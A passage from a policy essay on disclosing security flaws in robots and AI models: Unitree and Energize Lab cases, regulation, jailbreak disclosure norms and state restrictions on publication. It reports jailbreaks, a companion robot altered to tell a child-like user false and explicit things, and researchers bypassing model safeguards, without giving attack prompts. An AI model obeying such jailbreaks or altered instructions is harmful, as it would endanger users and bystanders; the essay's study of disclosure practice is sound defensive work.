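The next flaw was in how the robots check firmware updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that nobody tried to notify Unitree, "given past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". On the same day, Makris released a software tool that uses the flaw. AHA! knew of no public method for installing an altered update on a robot without its owner's knowledge, so the immediate danger was smaller than with the Bluetooth flaw. Some hobbyists would also welcome a way to modify robots they own.

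I would be easy to sympathize with the researchers here, but skipping the notice still seems like a mistake.

AHA! first heard from Makris on 30 December, 58 days before publication, and could itself have sent Unitree a copy with almost no effort. If Unitree had ignored it, owners would have been no worse off.

Laflamme had a much better experience in 2026. He found that Unitree's cloud service would help a user unlock a robot without checking that the user owned it. Unitree fixed this within about two months of his report and paid him $5,000 on 6 August for two sets of findings. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme considered the collaboration close to ideal.

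Several things could explain the change. Unitree had been through a year of bad publicity and hostile attention from Congress, and it was dealing with a different researcher. The American import restrictions of 28 July came after the repair work had started, so they can't have prompted it, although the company may have expected them.

The type of flaw matters at least as much. Unitree could repair its cloud service on its own servers, without updating any robots. Laflamme also found flaws in the robot's own software, and The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). The 2025 flaw was in the robots' software too. There is therefore little evidence that Unitree has improved at repairing the robots themselves, which is harder, and the best test will be how long it takes to fix the remaining flaws in the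 G1.

The three disclosures show that Unitree can answer a report, pay for it and repair the flaw, so its past silence is a weak reason for withholding notice in future. Three cases, known mostly from the researchers' accounts, are too little evidence to establish why the company's responses differed.

### Energize Lab's talking robots

In October 2026 The Verge published an investigation of Eiliko, a small companion robot made by Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 robots, along with 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 profiles of children. The company wouldn't answer questions about the exposed data.

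Azdoufal could also change what the robots said. He altered the memory of a reporter's Eiliko so that it claimed her parents had died in a car crash, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once.

A talking toy can't injure a child by physical force, so the American rules on injury fit this case badly. A lawyer would have to argue that the toy might persuade a child to do something dangerous. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation fits better because it treats protection against malicious outsiders as part of what can make a consumer product safe, and its recitals mention risks to children's mental health.

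The robots depend on Energize Lab's servers, so the company could probably fix much of the vulnerability without collecting the toys. A recall would be more useful if the company refused to act, because a regulator could then require refunds.

### The American restrictions on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", meaning mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs, to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC has to authorize most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, and new models of these robots generally can't get authorization unless the Department of War grants an exemption (FCC, 2026).

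ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes China as the main target, but the restriction applies to robots from every foreign country. A group of agencies convened by the White House decided that foreign robots as a class could disrupt supply chains, collect data on Americans or let somebody take control of them remotely, so the restriction doesn't depend on a flaw in a particular product. The House China Select Committee had earlier written to the defense and commerce secretaries and the FCC's chairman, asking them to examine Chinese robot makers, with Unitree as the example, largely because of the companies' alleged ties to China's military.

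The restriction is a poor remedy for a known weakness. Shops can still sell any model that the FCC has already authorized, and owners can keep using their robots. An authorized robot with an unrepaired flaw can therefore stay on sale, but its maker needs an exemption to introduce a safer successor. The restriction also doesn't apply to American robots with the same flaw.

The listing would also have made existing robots harder to repair, because rules the FCC adopted in 2025 bar makers from making even small changes to listed equipment, including security updates. The agency issued a waiver on the same day as the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows updates that protect American consumers. The agency had to issue similar waivers for drones and routers. If it lets the robot waiver lapse, owners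 of authorized robots could lose their security updates.

### Has a regulator ever recalled a robot over a security weakness?

As of early December 2026, no safety regulator appears to have ordered a robot recalled over a security weakness. Even the Jeep recall followed a request from NHTSA, not an order. The closest European precedent may be the recall of a children's smartwatch, the ENOX Safe-KID-One. Iceland notified other European countries of the recall in 2019 because a stranger could use the watch to locate or call the child wearing it.

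Part of the explanation is probably that no agency has robots as its main job. NHTSA has engineers who investigate cars and a legal power designed for cars. A robot dog might be a consumer product in a living room, work equipment in a warehouse and police equipment in Nottinghamshire, with a different authority responsible each time. The lack of reported serious injuries from hacked Unitree robots is a weaker explanation, because there were none from the hacked Jeeps or pacemakers either.

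A recall could work for some of these robots. If Unitree had a working fix for the 2025 flaw, a regulator could require the company or its importers to find the owners, install the fix and report how many robots they had reached. The companies would struggle to match the carmaker's 99%, because nobody has to register a robot. An update through the robot's app would help, but only with owners who still use the app.

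When a maker says that a fix may take years, a regulator has to choose between harsher measures, such as stopping sales, requiring refunds or telling owners to switch off the robot's wireless connections. The last of these costs the least, and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a robotics security specialist, gave Unitree owners similar advice in 2025. It would help less against a jailbreak, because an attacker could still speak to a robot that obeys spoken commands.

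### The EU Machinery Regulation

European regulators will soon have a clearer basis for acting. The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers many robots and adds safety requirements on tampering:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a dangerous situation.
- The maker must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them adequately against accidental or deliberate corruption.
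- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.
- Where the risks call for it, the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a dangerous situation.

A new robot with Unitree's 2025 flaw would almost certainly fail these requirements, because a stranger nearby could replace the software that keeps it from hurting people. The requirements apply less clearly to jailbreaks. The rule on corruption fits poorly because a spoken command doesn't alter the robot's software. The rule on malicious attempts fits better when a passer-by gives the command, but it may not apply when the owner does, because it concerns third parties and an owner is hardly one.

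If a machine presents a risk, national authorities can require the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it. A maker with reason to believe its machine breaks the rules must act without waiting for an order, and must tell the authorities if the machine is dangerous. The engineer's test of 1 March 2027 could therefore lead to a report under this Regulation even though nobody had attacked a customer.

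The Regulation doesn't apply to machines that makers placed on the market before 20 January 2027, so it won't cover the robots in these cases that people already own. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A maker of home robots might argue that this exclusion covers its product, and that argument could succeed more easily for a robot vacuum than for a robot that walks around a warehouse.

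The requirement to collect evidence may be the most useful one for investigators. NHTSA had to judge from owners' complaints whether anyone had hacked a Jeep. With a record of changes to a robot's software, an investigator could often tell whether a stranger had tampered with it, the owner had, or the robot was running the software its maker had installed when it hurt someone.

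## Whether publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers

Supporters of publication can point out that Fiat Chrysler repaired its older Jeeps only after two researchers said they would present the flaw at a conference. Opponents can cite St. Jude's patients, who learned that strangers might be able to attack their pacemakers about a year before any clinic could update the devices. Both sides want fewer injuries, and they mostly disagree about how soon attackers would find a method on their own and whether anyone can do something useful with a public warning.

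### The argument for openness

The case for publishing has four premises:

1. Attackers will find the method anyway, so secrecy gains little time.
2. Defenders need the details to build and test protections.
3. Makers repair weaknesses only under public pressure.
4. Users who know about a danger can protect themselves.

Most of the evidence that attackers will find a method anyway comes from ordinary software. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reports that independent groups using language models are finding the same flaws during the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. But this evidence comes from people who report what they find, and attackers may look elsewhere.

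Some jailbreaks are easy to rediscover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Secrecy would achieve very little for jailbreaks like these, but more for an attack that took experts months to develop.

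Some defenders need far more detail about an attack than others. A robot maker has to rerun the attack to check its filter, whereas the robot's owner only needs to know that spoken commands are unsafe. This supports giving the method to people who build defenses, but not to everyone. However, no one who finds an attack has a complete list of the people who build defenses.

Companies sometimes fix flaws without public pressure. Unitree repaired its cloud service within about two months of a private report. But companies often fail to act on private reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

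Whether users can protect themselves depends on the product. The owner of a robot dog can switch off its Bluetooth, but a patient can't remove a pacemaker. When a chatbot gives out weapon instructions, the people in danger usually aren't its users, so users' precautions won't help them. Helping users protect themselves is therefore one of the better reasons to warn people about robots, but it's probably the weakest part of the case for publishing chatbot jailbreaks.

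### The argument for restraint

Opponents of publication argue that it lowers the skill an attack requires, that flaws are slow or impossible to fix, and that people who find flaws can tell defenders privately. If all three claims are true, publication creates more attackers without adding much protection.

The point about skill is mostly right, because someone who copies a working jailbreak needs no training. Bagnall adds that language models make it easier to build an attack even from an announcement, so partial publication now helps unskilled attackers more than it used to. A foreign intelligence service gains much less because it already has skilled people. Unskilled attackers matter a great deal for home robots, since someone who wants to hurt a person with a robot may well be an angry neighbor.

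If a weakness is slow to repair, the finder can wait for the repair before publishing. But if repair is impossible, the choice is between keeping the weakness secret indefinitely and publishing it so that people can protect themselves as best they can. AI models often fall between these cases, because a developer can make an attack succeed less often but can rarely stop it altogether.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic. They say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They dispute Google's statement that such fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", noting that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, the case for private notice is stronger, since a short period of secrecy would be enough to fix the jailbreak.

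Some evidence suggests that private reporting works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports its attacks to developers and helps fix them. Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, though every model the institute tested could still be broken. He attributes such gains to the effort companies put into safeguards. It isn't clear how much of that effort followed from private reports.

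An independent researcher has far less access than a government institute. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programs they have. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. Anthropic's newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets finders publish once they have coordinated the timing.

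Finders sometimes can't tell defenders about an attack privately, and sometimes can do so only if they agree to stay silent for good. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post before a fix, but they want finders to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, may help by sending reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center.

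### Does the experience with software carry over to AI?

Much of the case for openness comes from computer security, where decades of argument ended in broad support for eventual publication. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether AI researchers could simply adopt that conclusion.

Their framework compares how much publication helps attackers and defenders. It helps attackers more if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and if they can understand and use it. The same is true of defenders, but they also need an effective countermeasure to exist, somebody willing to develop it, and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Software usually meets these extra conditions, because a programmer can write a patch and send it to millions of machines.

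Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication would often help defenders less in AI. They were writing soon after a dispute over programs that generate convincing text. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues had released Grover, which writes fake news, partly because it was also good at detecting it. Aaron Gokaslan had helped release a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. He argued that others could copy it too and that defenders needed such models. The problem with both arguments is that fake text exploits people's trust, which nobody can patch. A detector helps only if websites adopt it and readers believe the result. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research may do more to enable misuse than to prevent it.

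The main reply is that a jailbreak, unlike fake news, exposes a fault in a particular company's safeguards, which that company can often reduce with a filter. In their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe considered AI research in general, much of which gives people a new ability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't address that paper, but their claim that developers can usually fix reported jailbreaks supports the reply. The reply works well for hosted chatbots, but badly for open-weight models and for robots that are hard to update.

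Gokaslan was also right that secrecy wouldn't last, since anyone can now download models far stronger than GPT-2. Still, a year in which few people can make convincing fakes may be useful, even if everyone can make them afterwards.

### A model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose attackers cause one unit of harm each day that they have the method and the weakness is unfixed. If the finder tells only the maker, the maker fixes the weakness on day 90, and there is a 20% chance that attackers find the method before then, on day 45 on average. If the finder publishes at once, attackers have the method immediately, but public pressure leads the maker to fix the weakness on day 20.

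Suppose instead that the maker never repairs the weakness, and count the harm over a year. If the finder stays silent, attackers have a 60% chance of discovering the method, again halfway through the year on average. If the finder publishes, the harm depends on whether users can disconnect the product.

| What happens | Calculation | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice, repair on day 90 | 20% × 45 | 9 |
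| Publication, repair on day 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Silence, no repair | 60% × 182.5 | About 110 |
| Publication, no repair, all users disconnect by day 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Publication, no repair, nobody can do anything | 365 | 365 |

When a maker repairs its products, private notice does less than half as much harm as publication. The two would do equal harm if the chance of independent discovery were 44%, because 44% of 45 days is about 20 days. More generally, let *p* be that chance, *D* the days to repair after private notice and *R* the days to repair after publication. Publication does less harm only if *p* × *D*/2 is greater than *R*. Since *p* can't exceed 100%, this requires publication to make repair more than twice as fast.

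Nobody has good figures for *p*. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, pointed out that there was little academic work on how often independent parties find the same flaw, even though governments' decisions about disclosure depend partly on that rate. Bagnall's estimate of a third would raise the harm from private notice to 15 units, still less than 20. His figure counts duplicate reports rather than attacks, and he doesn't say how far apart the reports were.

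The 20-day assumption is also generous about how much public pressure speeds up repairs. If publication shortened the average repair in proportion to the effect that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured, repairs would take about 36 days instead of 90, and the break-even chance of discovery would rise to 80%.

A shorter deadline can achieve much of what supporters of publication want, but only with makers that take it seriously. If the maker repairs the weakness within 30 days of private notice, the expected harm is 15 units even if attackers are certain to find the method, so private notice is better than publication at any value of *p*.

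In the model, attackers do the same harm per day however they learn the method, but one attacker who finds it alone will probably do less than the many who could read about it. If publication doubled the daily harm, it would cause 40 units of harm, and the break-even chance would be 89%. Attackers may also ignore a published method. If the chance of their using it were below 45%, publication would do less harm than private notice, provided the 20% is the chance that attackers both find the method and use it.

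The results are very different when the maker won't repair anything. Silence then causes 110 units of harm, and publication causes either far less or far more. Suppose only some users disconnect by day 20 and the rest stay exposed all year. Publication does less harm than silence if the users who disconnect account for at least 74% of the danger. That is a high threshold. About three months after the Jeep recall, owners and dealers had dealt with only 38% of the cars, although disconnecting a robot is easier than updating a car.

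The model also allows only full publication or none. But owners can disconnect a robot without knowing how the attack works, so the finder could announce the danger and withhold the method. If everyone then disconnects by day 20, attackers have about a 3% chance of finding the method in that time, and the expected harm is a third of a unit. Even if the announcement made it certain that attackers would find the method within the 20 days, on average halfway through, the expected harm would be 10 units, half that of full publication.

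### How much to publish

Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish outputs that range from a general insight to a tool that anyone can use. For an attack on a home robot, the steps might look like this:

| What the finder publishes | Example | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | This robot has an unrepaired weakness | Owners know to look for an update | A reason to search |
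| Severity | A stranger can make it strike someone | Owners can decide whether to switch it off | A sign that searching is worthwhile |
| Class of method | The attack uses spoken commands | Owners can turn off the microphone, and other makers can check their robots | Much less to search through |
| Full method | The exact commands and how often they work | Researchers can reproduce the attack and test repairs | An attack they can copy |
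| Working tools | A program that carries out the attack | Makers can test many robots quickly | An attack that needs almost no skill |

For a conventional software flaw, each step down the table helps attackers considerably more than the one before. For a jailbreak, the last two steps differ much less in how much they help, because anyone who has the exact wording already has a working tool.

Project Zero's early notices stop at the first step. Willis says they are mainly for companies that build another firm's component into their own products. The supplier may have a fix long before it is passed on to their customers, and an early notice lets those companies prepare. A robot maker that buys its language model from another company is in the same position.

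But announcing that a language model has a jailbreak is nearly useless, because the UK institute has broken every model it tested. People need to know how severe the jailbreak is. They also need a reason to believe the claim, and a finder who withholds the method gives up the most convincing proof. St. Jude called the accusations about its heart devices false until federal agencies confirmed some of the weaknesses. A regulator or independent laboratory that had reproduced the attack could vouch for the warning without releasing the method.

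### What MLCommons withholds

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faced these choices in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests, first as written and then reworded with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to about 19%.

The consortium published each model's overall grade and how much worse the model did under attack. It published results for each type of harm and each broad category of attack only as averages across all eight models. The scoring rules and the error rates of its automated judge are also public.

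It withheld the specific attacks, prompts, code and settings, as well as results that would show which kind of harm or attack each model handled worst. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions. By publication, one member organization had reviewed how the team implemented the attacks.

Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They considered how severe and widespread that harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked mainly information or mainly materials. They were strictest about weapons of mass harm, for which they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models.

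MLCommons made a different decision about child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organizations that respond to abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in a later version. Because a wrong result about a named model is also harmful, the lack of reliable margins of error was a reason to withhold them this time that had nothing to do with attackers.

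The controls hide less from attackers than they appear to, because MLCommons took the techniques from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. A determined attacker could assemble a similar collection, though not the detailed record of what worked on which model. Secrecy may do more to protect the test from developers who would train their models on its prompts. People who submit attacks to JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark, must instead release them so that others can reproduce the results.

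The weak point is how the results are checked. A review by a consortium member is better than none, but outsiders will have more reason to trust the results once independent auditors have used the access they are supposed to have.

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute withheld the code and important details when they published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They had given at least six weeks' notice to the companies whose safeguards they had defeated.

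### What other researchers release

Most academics who build attack tools seem to take fewer precautions. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that break into computer systems on their own or with some human supervision. The survey covers attacks made with AI, not attacks on AI, so it's only indirect evidence about people who jailbreak models or robots, but both groups face a similar decision about what to release.

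Of the 54 papers, 31 acknowledged that the work was dual-use. Only 8 reported a specific countermeasure. Happe and Cito defined this as disclosing a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Half of the papers (27) released their code or attack prompts.

Recognizing the danger didn't seem to make researchers more cautious about release. Of the 27 papers that released something, 19 mentioned dual use, compared with 12 of the 27 that released nothing. Perhaps researchers who plan to release a tool feel more obliged to discuss the risk. Each group had four specific countermeasures.

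Researchers took much more care to protect their own laboratories. In 49 papers they described measures such as isolating the agent or having a person approve its actions. These measures prevent accidents during the experiment but don't limit what a stranger can do with the agent after downloading it.

The finding closest to jailbreak research is that in nine papers, researchers bypassed the safeguards of the model inside their agent to make the agent work, and none of the papers mentioned telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to regard such bypasses as routine. Developers can't judge whether a bypass teaches them anything new unless someone reports it, though they might not learn much from another report of a familiar trick.

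The survey counts what the papers mention, so it may miss researchers who warned a developer but didn't write it down. Happe and Cito also wrote one of the field's two earliest papers. Several leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that handle ethics badly. Happe and Cito doubt that this will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of the rules by describing the danger without reducing it.

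### Evidence of misuse after publication

There is little direct evidence about what attackers do with published attacks on AI, and most of it comes from companies that sell AI or security products.

Attackers try published jailbreaks. In a January 2025 report, Google described a group that entered publicly available jailbreak prompts into its Gemini model to get attack code, according to Fortune (2025). TechTarget reports that such attempts failed to get past Gemini's safeguards. Google could see only the attempts it detected, and it had no reason to publicize successful ones. Still, published jailbreaks evidently don't always work, perhaps because developers can read them too and block them.

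In 2026 Google searched an archive of the public web for prompt injections. It found mostly pranks and experiments that didn't use the advanced methods in recent research papers, and concluded that attackers weren't yet using this research at scale, according to SecurityWeek. But malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and the archive leaves out the major social media sites. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organized tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

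Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite accounts that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If these accounts are correct, dangerous people want jailbreaks and can get them. The accounts don't show whether the jailbreaks came from published research, online forums or the attackers' own experiments.

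There is better data on ordinary software. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI's help and disclosed in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities disclosed in that period, according to CyberScoop (2026). So attackers don't exploit most published flaws, at least at first.

Attackers are getting faster at exploiting the flaws they do use. Joos (2026) reports that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. In about 23% of cases, the first confirmed attack came on or before the day of disclosure, so attackers probably already knew about the flaw. In the rest it came later, as one would expect if attackers learn from publication. But defenders also find attacks more easily once they know what to look for, so some of these flaws may have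 been exploited for months before anyone noticed.

None of these figures compares published weaknesses with similar ones that researchers kept private, so they can't show how much harm publication causes. To get closer to an answer, developers of hosted models could search their records and report how often people tried a jailbreak in the weeks before and after its publication, and how many attempts succeeded.

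## Whether the state should restrict publication

Governments have tried to stop or delay the publication of dangerous findings through expert review, compulsory reporting, court orders and export licenses. They have rarely used these measures on research into attacks against AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from cases involving bird flu, ordinary software, car keys, subway tickets and encryption.

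### Expert review and the bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts, reviewed both papers before publication.

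The board can only advise. In late 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let somebody repeat the work. It had never given such advice before, according to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, count only one earlier case, the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, where the board quickly supported publication.

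A few months later, after the scientists had supplied unpublished data and revised their papers, the board changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some further clarifications. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne, and that the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help somebody misuse the research soon, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit from it.

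Eighteen experts still disagreed about what a reader could do with the paper after meeting its authors and hearing a classified briefing. A board for AI attacks would find this easier to judge, because it could run a jailbreak a few hundred times and measure what the model reveals, whereas nobody can ethically test whether a virus would start a pandemic.

Redaction also requires a way to pass the withheld details to people who need them. Both sides on the board agreed that scientists had no such mechanism and urgently needed one. Without it, redaction would have kept the details from flu laboratories as well as from terrorists.

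The Dutch government went beyond advice and required Fouchier to get an export license. European Union export rules, written to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, require a license for some technical information, and the government treated his submission to an American journal as an export. Officials saw the license as the only instrument they had (van der Bruggen 2015, *Gain-of-Function Debate*). CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he at first planned to publish without one, which could have brought him six years in prison. He then applied under protest and got the license at the end of April 2012.

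Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the gap to the license, although the American board had also asked for more changes to Fouchier's paper than to Kawaoka's. The society adds that nobody knew whether Fouchier would have needed a license to publish in a European journal. If he would not have, the rule depended on where the journal was based, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the paper was.

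Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because the center had received its license and so had nothing to sue over. This left the main legal question unanswered. A scientist who gets a license can't challenge the licensing rule, and one who refuses to apply risks prison, so a doubtful rule can stay in force for a long time without a court reviewing it.

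### American policy after the 2025 order

American policy now focuses on restricting experiments rather than publication. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which alters a pathogen in ways that make it more dangerous. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding such work. If an experiment merely might have a dangerous result, an independent body must review it first, normally within 90 days. A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

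The bird flu experiments would probably fall under this funding ban today, because they made a virus spread more easily and between new hosts. If the ban had existed then, it would have prevented the research and therefore the dispute over publishing it.

The policy is much milder on publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky papers. Institutions that receive federal money must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and an agency can make limits on information a condition of a grant. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous research, including privately funded research, would require a new statute.

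Microbiologists object that the ban covers work the country needs to prepare for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance.

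The policy mostly exempts purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves foreign countries or institutions of concern. The policy therefore does not cover research on jailbreaking a language model.

### Is an AI attack like a pathogen?

People who want biosecurity-style review for AI attacks argue, by analogy with pathogen research, that some knowledge is so dangerous that experts should see it before the public does. Such review worked tolerably well for pathogens, but partly because of features that attacks on AI systems often lack.

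| | Altered flu virus | Jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | Attack on a home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do the research | A few specially equipped laboratories | Anyone with an account | Anyone who can buy the robot |
| What an attacker needs besides the paper | A laboratory, controlled materials, years of training | An account, plus whatever the planned crime requires | Access to a robot near the victim |
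| Who can remove the weakness | Nobody, and a vaccine can take years | The developer, for most attempts | The maker, if it answers reports and owners install updates |
| Worst plausible result | A pandemic | Depends on what the model then helps with | Death or injury of people nearby, and more if the attack spreads between robots |

Biosecurity review can reach most of the relevant scientists because governments fund them and license their laboratories. If review misses a dangerous paper, the shortage of materials and skill still protects the public. No comparable shortage protects people from a published jailbreak that makes a robot hit someone. This makes publication more immediately dangerous than in biology, but it also lets a finder work at home and post the result without applying to anyone for funding or a license.

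A board would also have far too much to review. The American board ruled on two cases in its first ten years, but the one project that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe could have sent it tens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks. If each review took 90 days, it would take three times as long as the 30 days that Project Zero will, from 2028, give software makers to repair a flaw.

Supporters of review could answer that it doesn't need to catch everyone. The most powerful attacks may come from well-funded groups that would obey the rules, and their papers may contain methods an amateur wouldn't find. This is a reasonable argument for a small review system, though such groups are often careful already. For example, the UK AI Security Institute withheld the code and important details of its attack, though no law required it to.

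The analogy with biology is strongest for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, because the feared result is the same. It is stronger still if the model is open-weight and nobody can patch it. But the attacker still needs a laboratory and materials, and the state already controls some of these. Tighter checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA might protect people better than a ban on publishing the jailbreak, since they would also stop an attacker who had found a different one.

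### China's 48-hour rule

China restricts the publication of vulnerabilities and requires companies to report them to the state. The rule took effect on 1 September 2021, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). A company that learns of a vulnerability in its networked product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the text, which bars researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the maker offers a repair and from releasing programs built to exploit it. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes an exception for researchers who coordinate early publication with both the maker and the ministry.

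The state learns of the flaw even if an independent researcher never writes to the ministry, because she has to involve the maker before she can publish, and the maker has to report the flaw within two days.

This affects foreigners who report flaws to Chinese companies, even if they have never thought about Chinese law. Unitree is a Chinese company, and a robot dog with a network connection probably counts as a network product. When Makris and his colleagues told Unitree about the Bluetooth flaw in May 2025, the company probably had to tell the ministry within two days, more than four months before owners heard of it. Researchers who notify a Chinese manufacturer before the public may therefore also be giving the Chinese government early notice. That is a better reason to hesitate before notifying Unitree than the company's rudeness, although owners outside China still need the repair.

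The best-known punishment concerned Log4j, a free logging program used in a vast number of systems. In November 2021 an Alibaba researcher found a severe flaw in it and privately told the team that maintains it, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud subsidiary from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. Scott and colleagues couldn't establish whether the ministry relied on the new rule or on a contract.

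Scott and colleagues tested whether the rule had deterred Chinese researchers from disclosing flaws, using public records of who had reported them to Microsoft, Red Hat and others. They found a smaller and less consistent effect than they had expected. Their study came out only a year after the rule took effect, and public credits don't show whether a ministry saw a flaw first.

Cary and Del Rosso found clearer signs of delay inside China. One national database published fewer vulnerabilities after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in industrial control systems. They think its staff were probably waiting for the flaws to be fixed. Withholding the flaws kept them from attackers who read databases, but also from factory operators who could have disconnected a vulnerable machine.

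Researchers abroad aren't bound by the rule and continue to publish. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined whether China had tightened its practice after Anthropic began giving selected defenders access to its strongest models. The number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products rose from 50 to 57 a month. China's rule was in force throughout, so the rise doesn't measure its overall effect, but it suggests that one country's ban can't keep flaws in exported products secret.

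The more serious worry is that the state uses the reports for hacking. The ministry passes them to China's national emergency response center, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state-linked groups were using more flaws that were previously unknown, and called the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

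China's intelligence services have other sources of software flaws. A separate program gets at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year from 151 security companies. Leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, for flaws found at a Chinese hacking contest. According to Insurance Journal (2025), that suggests the contest was supplying flaws to the ministry. Chinese hackers might therefore have used more unknown flaws even without the 2021 rule. Still, the rule gives officials early access to flaws that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves until they were fixed.

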